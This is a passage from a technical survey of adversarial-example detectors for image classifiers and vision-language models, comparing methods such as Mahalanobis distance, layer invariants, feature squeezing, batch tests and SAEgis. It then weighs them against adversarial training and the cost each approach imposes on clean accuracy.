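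The researchers followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack. At each step the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the network changed its label. They expected an attacked image to approach the wrong class's cluster without quite reaching it. If it comes very close, density will miss it, so they added a second measure based on dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random. They kept dropout on at the time of use, ran each image 50 times and measured how much the output probabilities *ŷ* varied:

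*U*(*x*) = mean(*ŷ*ᵀ*ŷ*) − mean(*ŷ*)ᵀ mean(*ŷ*)

The two measures catch different attacks. When the iterative attack on CIFAR-10 continued well after the label changed, the network assigned very high confidence to the wrong label. Only 4% of the attacked images then had a higher *U* than their originals, but 98.8% had a lower density.

A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability, combines the two measures. Its AUROC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The harmless images included some with random noise as large as the attacker's change, which made the test harder than one with only clean images. However, Feinman and colleagues trained the regression on all four kinds of attack that they tested. Although they describe the method as oblivious to the attack algorithm, only the two measures are, because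 the regression learned its weights from those attacks.

The weights can greatly affect how well a detector works. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar detector that used the network's highest class probability instead of dropout. For one CIFAR-10 network, the detector's AUROC against the iterative attack was 96.8% when it was trained on that attack and 3.1% when it was trained on FGSM. At 3.1%, it ranked nearly every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones. This is probably because it learned from FGSM to treat low confidence as a sign of attack, while the iterative attack produces high confidence.

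### Distance to the class averages

The detector that Lee and colleagues proposed replaces the sum over neighbours with a distance to each class's average. Write *f*(*x*) for the activations, μ_c for their average over the training images of class *c*, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the deviations from those averages, shared by all classes. The score is

*M*(*x*) = max over *c* of −(*f*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_c)

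This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so low values indicate anomalies. Σ⁻¹ adjusts for the normal spread in each direction, as in the PCA detector.

Suppose a network has only two activations and two classes, cats and dogs. The activations average (0, 0) for cats and (6, 0) for dogs. Within each class, the first activation has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The network receives two images whose activations are each at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the dog average.

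| Activations | Squared distance to dogs | Squared distance to cats | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 2²/4 = 1 | 8²/4 = 16 | 99.9% |
| (6, 2) | 2²/0.25 = 16 | 6²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 25 | 98.9% |

If real dogs follow a bell-shaped distribution, 61% of them lie farther out than the image at (8, 0), and only about 1 in 3,000 lie farther out than the one at (6, 2). A threshold at a squared distance of 6 would reject 5% of real dogs and easily catch the image at (6, 2). The class probability hardly changes because, under these assumptions, it depends only on the difference between the two squared distances, and the odd second activation adds 16 to both. A network can therefore give a class a probability close to 1 even when the input resembles nothing in its training data.

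Lee and colleagues give some evidence that it is reasonable to assume activations are bell-shaped, although real ones need not be. When they assigned each test image to the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance, the results were about as accurate as the network's own.

They added two refinements. The first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises *M*, which tends to raise it more for normal inputs than for foreign ones. The second computes *M* at several layers and takes a weighted sum. They tested both on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the foreign images. At an FPR of 5%, *M* from the last layer alone caught 54.5% of the foreign images. Adding the pixel change raised this to 92.3%, and using both refinements raised it to 96.4%. But they had tuned the detector on SVHN examples. When they tuned it on FGSM attacks instead, it caught 75.8%.

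Weighting the layers requires examples of anomalies, so the full detector loses the advantage of training only on clean data. Its AUROC against attacks on a CIFAR-10 network was as follows.

| Attack | Weights trained on the same attack | Weights trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Iterative (BIM) | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| CW | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% |

Most of the performance carries over to unfamiliar attacks, which is much better than the density detector managed. DeepFool is the exception.

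### A second network trained on activations

Instead of choosing a formula, a designer can train a network to find one. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small network to an intermediate layer of the classifier. It outputs *p*(*x*), the estimated probability that *x* is an attacked input. They first train the classifier as usual and freeze its weights. Then they make an attacked copy *x*′ of every training image and train the small network to minimise the average of

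−log(1 − *p*(*x*)) − log *p*(*x*′)

The loss is small when *p* is near 0 for the original image and near 1 for its attacked copy. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 45,000 images and their attacked copies, with a 32-layer classifier that was 91.3% accurate on clean images.

This design can detect patterns that no one would think to write down as a formula, but it depends more than the others on the attacks chosen for training. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one attack also worked on similar and weaker ones. This doesn't establish whether it would work on stronger or different attacks. To prepare for attackers who also target the detector, they proposed generating new attacks on both networks throughout training so the detector keeps adapting.

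Like Miller and colleagues, they consider knowledge of the detector a stronger assumption than knowledge of the classifier, because the detector's output usually stays inside the system. But a system that withholds a label or asks for another photo still reveals that the detector flagged the input, and an attacker can learn from this over repeated attempts.

### Checks across the layers

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses every layer without needing attack samples. Its idea of an invariant comes from software security, where a program can check while it runs that certain conditions still hold. The detector checks two conditions, called value invariants and provenance invariants.

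A value invariant describes which activations are normal at one layer. For each layer, the researchers train a one-class support vector machine, a model that fits a boundary around clean examples without needing any others. A provenance invariant describes how activity in one layer normally leads to activity in the next. Modelling this directly is impractical because one of their networks has 802,816 units in a single layer. They therefore attach a new softmax output to each layer *l* and train only that output to predict the class:

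*D*ₗ(*x*) = softmax(*W*ₗ *f*ₗ(*x*) + *b*ₗ)

Another one-class model then learns which pairs (*D*ₗ(*x*), *D*ₗ₊₁(*x*)) are normal. For a ten-class network, each pair is only 20 numbers. In the paper's example, an early layer detects wings and teeth and classifies the input as "bat", which the next layer may reasonably change to "bird", whereas a change from "dog" to "bird" would be suspicious. A final one-class model combines the results from all the layers.

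The two kinds of check complement each other. On CIFAR-10, the value models alone caught every FGSM image and the provenance models alone caught 52%. FGSM changes all the pixels a little, which shifts the early activations but has little effect on which units are active. For a version of the CW attack that changes only a few pixels, the value models caught 63% and the provenance models 98%.

Together they caught all the pixel-level attacks on MNIST at an FPR of at most 3.8%, and at least 91% of the images from each attack on CIFAR-10 at about 4%. On ImageNet they caught at least 89%, but the FPR ranged from 7.2% to 14.6% depending on the network, so in the worst case they rejected about one clean photo in seven. Ma and colleagues generated 100 attacked images per attack for each network, so even catching all 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

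The detector in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) also uses only clean data, but combines the layers with standard statistical tests. For an image that the network labels "dog", it works as follows.

1. At each layer, it finds the *k* clean images with the most similar activations and counts how many belong to each class. Call these counts *k*ᵢ.
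2. It compares the counts with the shares πᵢ that are usual at that layer for images labelled "dog", using *T* = Σ *k*ᵢ log(*k*ᵢ / (*k*πᵢ)). A larger *T* means a less typical neighbourhood.
3. It converts *T* into a p-value, the share of clean images labelled "dog" whose *T* is at least as large.
4. It combines the layers by Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of their p-values. The result is an overall value *q* for "dog".
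5. It repeats these steps for every other class *c*, as if *c* were the true class, and computes the score log(max *q*_c / *q*_dog).

Suppose that *k* is 10 and that the neighbours of a "dog" are usually 90% dogs and 10% cats. An image whose neighbours are nine dogs and one cat has a *T* of 0. An image whose neighbours are four dogs and six cats has a *T* of 4 log(4/9) + 6 log(6/1), or about 7.5. If four layers give p-values of 0.2, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.001, which is much stronger evidence than any single layer provides.

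Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, but tests on layers of the same network are not, so the combined p-value of 0.001 is too small. The false assumption may also result in poorly weighted layers, but it doesn't distort the FPR, because the designer sets the final threshold from the scores of clean images.

The ratio in step 5 is suited to attacked images. A cat image altered to be classified as a dog should look unusual for a dog and fairly typical for a cat, so its ratio is high. A foreign input need not resemble any class, so the researchers score it with −log *q*_dog alone. In their experiments, the detector had higher average precision than five others in almost every test on attacked images. On foreign inputs, it beat the other detectors that used only clean data but not the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained on examples of foreign images.

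### Comparing predictions on a simplified copy

A designer who can't read the activations can still run the network twice. Feature squeezing, which Ma and colleagues describe and test, makes simplified copies of the image by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing. It then compares the network's output probabilities *F* for the original with those for each copy *s*ⱼ(*x*):

score = max over *j* of ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*s*ⱼ(*x*))‖

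One detector compares the network's output for an image with its output for a copy reduced to 16 levels per colour. If the image is a clean picture of a dog, the network should still classify the copy as a dog. If the network gives the original a 90% probability of "dog" and 10% of "cat", but gives the copy 20% and 80%, the absolute differences add up to 1.4 out of a possible 2, and the detector rejects the image. MagNet makes a similar comparison with a copy produced by an autoencoder. VisionGuard, a later detector, makes its copy with lossy compression of the kind used in JPEG files.

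Detection depends on whether the simplification removes the attacker's change. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 4.9%, feature squeezing caught at least 98% of the images from the L∞ version of the CW attack, but only 55% from the iterative attack and 21% from FGSM. Ma and colleagues suggest that the simplifications are unsuitable for these attacks on colour images.

The arithmetic of rounding may explain part of this. Reducing 256 levels to 16 puts the remaining levels 17 steps apart. If an attacker shifts a pixel by 2 steps, rounding erases the shift about 15 times in 17. The other 2 times, the pixel crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 17 steps, so the average shift is still 2. An attack that pushes every pixel in a chosen direction can therefore still work after rounding, because the network adds up many small effects. Most MNIST pixels are nearly pure black or white, far from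 a rounding boundary, so rounding does remove the change in those images.

Prediction comparison needs little access to the network, but it is only partly independent of it because the same network classifies both the original input and the simplified copy. If the network labels an altered image of a cat "dog" both before and after simplification, the two predictions agree and the detector accepts the image.

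### Testing a batch of inputs together

The detectors described so far check one input at a time. Another approach is to test whether a batch of recent inputs could have come from the same source as a reference set of clean inputs. Averaging over fifty images, for example, may reveal a shift too small to notice in one.

The usual measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel κ, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. If *x* and *x*′ are clean inputs and *y* and *y*′ come from the batch,

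MMD² = E[κ(*x*, *x*′)] + E[κ(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[κ(*x*, *y*)]

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and 0.5 between the groups, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the groups have the same distribution, MMD² is 0. To decide whether 0.2 is large, the system pools both groups, splits them at random many times and recomputes MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the random ones. This permutation test keeps the chance of a false alarm on a clean batch at 5% or less, provided the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set.

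Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, published in June, argue that MMD mostly detects a shift in the average and overlooks changes in spread. Their detector, also called USAD, reads the network's last hidden layer and computes two other measures. Variance discrepancy compares how spread out the two groups are. With a kernel that gives every input a similarity of 1 to itself, the spread of a group is

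*V* = 1 − (average similarity between different members)

and the measure is the squared difference between the two values of *V*. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy adds random noise to each image several times, records how the activations vary in response, and applies MMD to these patterns of variation. It relies on attacked images often lying near a boundary between classes, where small changes have larger effects. USAD puts both measures in a vector *t* and combines them as *t*ᵀΣ⁻¹*t*, with Σ estimated from clean batches.

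In tests on a CIFAR-10 network attacked using PGD with a budget of 4/255, USAD raised an alarm for every batch of 10 attacked images, while an earlier MMD detector that reads the same kind of activations did so for 29% of them. Detection is harder when a batch also contains clean images. In batches of 50 with 10 attacked images, USAD raised an alarm 35% of the time, compared with 78% for variance discrepancy alone. Combining measures can therefore reduce detection power when one of them provides most of the signal, although Zhou and colleagues found the combination much harder to evade than either part.

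These results apply mainly to an attacker who sends many altered inputs in a short time, for example while probing the system. Batch tests offer little protection against rare attacks. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million inputs, most affected batches would contain a single attack and would trigger an alarm about as often as clean batches. A million inputs make 20,000 batches of 50, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms covering 50,000 inputs, as many as a single-input detector with an FPR of 5% would reject. A batch alarm also doesn't identify which images were attacked, and a harmless change such as a new camera can trigger it.

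### When the network changes

A detector that reads activations may also stop working when the network is updated, even if nobody attacks, because the new version has different activations. In *GraphRectify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who designed the response-profile detector, try to move a detector from an old network to a new one.

Their detector condenses the activations at four depths into four lists of 128 numbers, called nodes. It measures how similar the nodes are to each other, mixes information between similar ones, and turns the result into a probability of attack. When the network changes, the designer keeps this part fixed and trains only a new interface. For each depth, the interface computes a node *v*ₜ from the new network and corrects it using the node *v*ₛ that the old network produces for the same image:

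*ṽ* = *v*ₜ + 0.1 × tanh(*R*(*v*ₜ, *v*ₛ))

Here *R* is a small trained network. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so the correction can't change any number in the node by more than 0.1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested transferring detectors among three networks on three image collections, using attacks that targeted the detector as well as the classifier. Transferred detectors had an average AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for detectors trained from scratch on the new network. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, these figures correspond to catching about 50% and 41% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. Transfer helped most when the new network came from a different family, where the AUROC was 85.0%, compared with 78.1% from scratch. When only 1% of the training data was available for the new network, training from scratch was better, at 78.9% compared with 76.4%.

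Without adaptation, the old detector had an AUROC of 29.9%, which is worse than guessing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks' activations. The attacks probably contributed too, since they were designed to lower the detector's score and the unadapted detector had not been trained to resist them on the new network.

The method requires the old network to process every input along with the new one, so the operator has to keep running the network it meant to replace.

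### Sparse features in vision-language models

The newest work applies similar ideas to vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) presents a detector called SAEgis, which uses a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce a model's activations through a wide internal layer in which only a few entries may be active at once. The layer in SAEgis has 32,768 entries, called features, and at most 64 are active for each part of the image. Features often correspond to recognisable patterns, and the detector is based on the idea that some of them respond to an attacker's changes.

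To find these, the designer runs clean and attacked images through the model. Each feature *i* gets a score for each image:

(highest activation of *i*) × log(1 + number of image parts where *i* is active)

For each feature, the designer subtracts the average score on clean images from the average on attacked ones, then keeps the 256 features with the largest difference. For a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 are active in each part, averages the counts and rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold so that 2% of a sample of clean images exceed it.

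The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, and chose the features using 800 clean and 100 attacked images. On test images from the same collection and the same attack, SAEgis with three layers caught 97% of attacks on average. A simpler detector that compares ordinary activations with the averages for clean and attacked images did equally well.

The two detectors differed when the kind of image changed, for example from medical images to everyday photos. Both still caught over 96% of attacks, but SAEgis rejected about 8% of clean images across these tests and the simpler detector about 48%, as calculated from the reported precision and recall. In some cases SAEgis also rejected far more than its 2% target. With features and threshold chosen on medical images, it rejected 19 to 22 of 100 clean photos from one collection in the tests with the two stronger attacks. The threshold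 was unreliable even without a change in the kind of image, because a 2% cut-off set on 100 clean images depends on the two or three highest scores.

The choice of layer mattered when the attack changed. With features chosen using an older attack, a late layer caught only 35% of a newer attack's images in one collection. The first vision layer caught 91%, and three layers together caught 99%. This fits the earlier evidence that attacked images are easier to separate from clean ones near the input. The autoencoder's reconstruction error, the signal MagNet relies on, hardly differed between clean and attacked images. None of the three attacks tested took SAEgis into account.

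### What each type needs

The table lists what a designer needs to build each detector. All of them need some clean images, if only to set a threshold.

| Detector | Clean data | Attack samples | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Training images with labels | Only to combine the two measures | Last hidden layer, and a network with dropout |
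| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | Training images with labels | To weight the layers; foreign images can serve instead | Activations, and gradients for the pixel change |
| Second network (Metzen and colleagues) | Training images | One for every clean image | An intermediate layer |
| Invariants (Ma and colleagues) | Training images with labels | None | All layers |
| Layer-wise tests (Raghuram and colleagues) | Labelled images that the network did not train on | None | All layers |
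| Prediction comparison | A sample for the threshold | None | Output probabilities only |
| Batch tests (Zhou and colleagues) | A reference set | None | Last hidden layer |
| Transferred detector (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | Training images for both networks | For both networks | Four layers of the old network and the new one |
| Sparse features (SAEgis) | 500,000 samples for the autoencoder, 900 images for features and threshold | 100, or as few as 10 with weaker results | One to three layers |

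## The case for hardening the network, and what each approach costs on clean inputs

Every detector described so far leaves the network as easy to fool as before. If an altered picture of a cat gets past the detector, the network still labels it "dog", and if the detector catches it, the user gets no label. Hardening changes the network so that it labels the altered picture "cat".

Hardening usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images, which is the main objection to it. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged, but a false alarm can deprive the user of a correct answer, so a fair comparison has to count both kinds of loss.

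### Training on the worst allowed change

The main way to harden a network is adversarial training, which trains it on attacked images with their correct labels. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the goal as

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

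Here θ stands for the weights of the network *f*, and the sum runs over the training images *x* with their labels *y*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget ε that raises the loss the most. The designer then looks for weights that keep even these worst-case losses small, which is the outer minimum. If ε is 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

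Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so designers usually approximate it with PGD, the iterative attack.

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, work out which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, and move every pixel a small step that way. If a pixel has moved by more than ε, bring it back to the limit. Repeat this several times, often seven to ten.
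3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and compute new attacks, because the network has changed.

Step 2 slows training because each small step takes roughly as much computation as ordinary training on the same batch. Wang, Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

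Training with a single large attack step saves time but sometimes fails badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step FGSM attacks and a budget of 12/255 correctly labelled 80.2% of clean images but 0.0% of images attacked with AutoAttack. Such a network has learned to resist the one-step attack but nothing stronger, and this failure can't be detected from its accuracy on clean images.

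### How hardened networks have held up

The strongest argument for adversarial training is that networks trained this way have kept some of their robustness through years of attacks designed to beat them, which few detectors have done. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests published networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by robust accuracy, using a lower figure if someone has found a more effective attack. Madry and colleagues' 2018 adversarially trained network still labels 44.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the best known attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network.

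This record applies to adversarial training, not to hardening in general. RobustBench also lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that Croce and Hein, who assembled AutoAttack, tried it on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than previously reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

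A hardened network also returns an answer where a detector rejects the input. This matters most when the rejection itself helps the attacker. Suppose someone wants to disable a shop's system for identifying products by camera. With a detector, the attacker only has to make the images look suspicious enough for the system to reject them. A hardened network would still identify many of the products. Yet each of the detector's rejections would count as a success under robust accuracy with detection.

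Wang and colleagues, who designed the GAN-based detector, object that adversarial training on some attacks may leave a network vulnerable to others. The evidence on this is mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues trained large networks only on L∞ attacks, and found that robust accuracy also rose by about 14 points against L2 attacks and 13 points against L1 attacks, compared with the best earlier networks trained in the same way. But Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the testers chose the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Adversarial training also does nothing about foreign inputs, so a hardened food classifier still has to label the selfie as some kind of food.

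### Balancing clean and attacked images

A network under attack may mislabel an image that it already got wrong when clean, or one that it labeled correctly until the attacker made an allowed change. On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' network mislabels 12.9% of test images when they are clean and another 43.1% only after the attack.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a variant of adversarial training called TRADES that gives each kind of failure its own term. In its usual form, the loss for an image is

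*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. The designer chooses β, which sets how much weight this difference gets in the total loss.

Suppose a network with two classes gives a clean picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat", and gives the worst altered copy 60%. The first term is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. The divergence is about 0.23, so with β set to 5 the second term is 1.13. Training on this image will therefore mostly make the two answers agree, even if that reduces accuracy on the original somewhat.

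Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% without improving robust accuracy, which went from 71.2% to 70.7%. Earlier researchers had found that 5 worked best for WideResNets, another family of image networks, and Wu and colleagues conclude that designers have to tune β for each type of network.

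Some settings of TRADES also cause gradient masking, according to work that Talluri reviews. An attacker can then no longer use the gradients to work out how to change the input, so weak attacks fail even though harmful changes exist. The network can look robust until someone tries a better attack.

### Noise and other changes to the training data

Adversarial training is a kind of data augmentation, which means adding altered or artificial examples to the training data. Designers usually augment data to add variety rather than to defend against attacks, for example by mirroring, cropping or recolouring photographs. A mirrored photograph of a dog is still a picture that a camera might take, so this usually improves accuracy on clean inputs, but it gives little protection against attacks.

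Training on random noise may take less computation than training on attacks, but it is a poor substitute. Random noise moves the result much less than an attacker's change of the same size, as calculated earlier, so a network can learn to ignore the noise without being trained on anything like the attack. *VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) describes an early defence that trained networks on images with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Carlini and Wagner later reported that this defence was not robust.

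Noise works better when the system also uses it at the time of classification. In randomised smoothing, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues, the network classifies many noisy copies of an image and the system returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and *p* the share of copies that get the winning label. If *p* is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

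σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 90%, the limit is 0.64. Apart from a small chance of sampling error in *p*, this guarantee covers every attack of that size, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The network has to train on noisy images to classify the copies well, and heavy noise hides fine detail, so designers pay for a larger guarantee with clean accuracy.

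Adding artificial images to the training set can improve both clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues used 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Trained only on real images, their network reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against PGD. When nine-tenths of the training images were artificial, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%.

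Whether augmentation helps or hurts clean accuracy seems to depend on what it teaches the network. Mirrored images and well-made synthetic images add plausible examples of each class. Heavy noise and adversarial changes teach the network to ignore details, including some that help it classify clean images.

### Why clean accuracy can fall

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes this last point precise with a small mathematical model. Each input belongs to one of two classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1, and has two kinds of features.

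- One robust feature equals *y* with probability 95% and −*y* otherwise.
- Many non-robust features each follow a bell curve with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

With 10,000 non-robust features and η = 0.03, each feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. For high clean accuracy, a classifier should use the average and ignore the robust feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

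An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move each non-robust feature towards the wrong class, which changes the mean of their average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. The classifier's accuracy then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is still 95% accurate, because that feature is either +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

Adversarial training would favor the robust feature. Under the worst allowed change, each non-robust feature contributes 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03 on average, so giving it any weight does harm. The robust feature still contributes at least 0.94 whenever it is right. In this example, hardening lowers clean accuracy by about five points because the network learns to rely on the robust feature, as the designer intended.

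A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the problem. Consider any classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The robust feature is wrong for 5% of inputs, and the classifier can make mistakes on only 1%, so it must side with the other features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the robust feature is wrong. The attacker can make the 95% of inputs with a correct robust feature look just like these cases. The classifier will then side with the altered features at least four-fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. The general bound, for a classifier whose clean accuracy is 1 − *d* and a robust feature that is right with probability *p*, is

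robust accuracy ≤ *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Unlimited training data would not change this result, because it follows from the features themselves.

If real images have non-robust features of many strengths, a larger budget should make more of them unusable and gradually lower clean accuracy. The results in *Catastrophic Overfitting* fit this explanation. The training method with the best robust accuracy had a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 89.0% at a budget of 2/255, 79.8% at 8/255 and 71.1% at 12/255. These results don't prove the explanation, because accuracy may also fall if the harder task needs more data or a larger network.

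### What more data and larger networks change

The model shows that a trade-off can exist, but not how large it has to be for photographs. The 95% accuracy of its robust feature is an assumption. People recognise most objects in photographs despite changes of 8/255, which suggests that photographs contain enough robust information for much higher accuracy. Some of the observed loss may therefore occur because networks have seen too few examples to learn this information.

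Results since 2018 support this reply. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| First place on RobustBench, trained with 300 million artificial images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS, 2024, which combines an ordinary and a hardened network | 95.19% | 69.71% |
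| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Wu and colleagues got the best result in both columns by using a larger network and training it for longer. Their smaller network had 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data. Training it for 6,000 passes raised both figures, and so did using a larger network. The result in the table combines the larger network with 10,000 passes.

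RobustBench's corrections can change how robust a network appears. The MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on the leaderboard, but an attack adapted to its design lowered the score to 73.10%.

For ImageNet, researchers usually set the budget at 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a version of MeanSparse as the best network on that leaderboard, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust figure may be somewhat high, given the correction on CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a network of a billion weights, trained on more than a billion images from the web. To keep the computation manageable, they used small images and one-step attacks for most of the training, then finished with full-sized images and three-step attacks.

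Changes to the training procedure bring smaller gains. *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of one hardened ImageNet network from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by almost one percentage point. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean and robust accuracy than two standard versions of adversarial training.

Hardening still lowers clean accuracy, but the size of the drop depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The first-placed network in the table is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary one, which is smaller and was trained on far less data. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5%, which is 5.8 points above the first-placed network.

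Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 hardened networks with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The hardened networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For about half the networks, Bunzel used a similar design because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. Some of the hardened networks were also trained on more data than their ordinary counterparts, so hardening may have lowered their accuracy by more than the measured difference.

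The averages include many old networks, and the loss of clean accuracy has been shrinking. The hardened ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary network of the time. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, about 14 points below the best ordinary network by then.

### What a false alarm costs

Kantaros and colleagues write that VisionGuard "does not affect the accuracy of the target classifier". This is true if accuracy means the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, but users receive only the labels that the detector lets through.

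*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) allows a direct comparison because it tests one hardened network both as a classifier and as a check on a separate, ordinary classifier. When used as a check, the hardened network is called the verifier, and the system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the ordinary classifier's label. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier is 93.0% accurate, the verifier is 85.7% accurate when it classifies images alone, and the combined system rejects 5.6% of clean images.

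Rejections reduce the share of all clean images that get a correct answer by anywhere from 0 points, if the classifier got every rejected image wrong, to 5.6 points, if it got every one right. The table gives the share that remains in each case.

| System | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 93.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| With detector, rejecting only wrong answers | 93.0% | 1.5% | 5.6% |
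| With detector, rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rate | 87.8% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| With detector, rejecting only right answers | 87.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Verifier alone | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far set their thresholds on all clean images, including those the classifier mislabelled, but they do not state whether the 5.6% false-positive rate measured on test images also includes mislabelled ones. If it covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly, the share of correct answers is 87.8%, which is still within the range of 87.4% to 93.0%. The 93.0% comes from the full test set. On the 2,000 images that gave the other two figures, the classifier was 93.4% accurate, which changes the range to 87.9% to 93.4%.

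If the rate covers all clean images, the true figure is probably above 87.8%. The verifier should give less support to wrong labels than to right ones, so it should reject a larger share of misclassified images than of correctly classified ones.

On CIFAR-10, then, using the hardened network as a detector reduces clean accuracy less than replacing the classifier with it. The advantage is less clear on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the classifier is 96.7% accurate and the system rejects 5.1% of clean images. A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, so more of the false alarms must fall on correct answers. Here the classifier is wrong on only 3.3% of images, so the system must reject some correct answers even if it catches every mistake. It is left with correct answers on between 91.6% and 94.9% of images, compared with 93.2% for the verifier alone.

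The comparison also favors the detector, because the verifier is a small network without the data that the best hardened networks use. The top-ranked network on RobustBench classifies 93.7% of clean images correctly and rejects none, which is above the whole range for the CIFAR-10 detector. A larger ordinary classifier would raise the detector's range too, so neither comparison is quite fair. Clean accuracy also doesn't measure how well the verifier catches attacks, and a detector that misses most of them is a poor choice even if it loses little clean accuracy.

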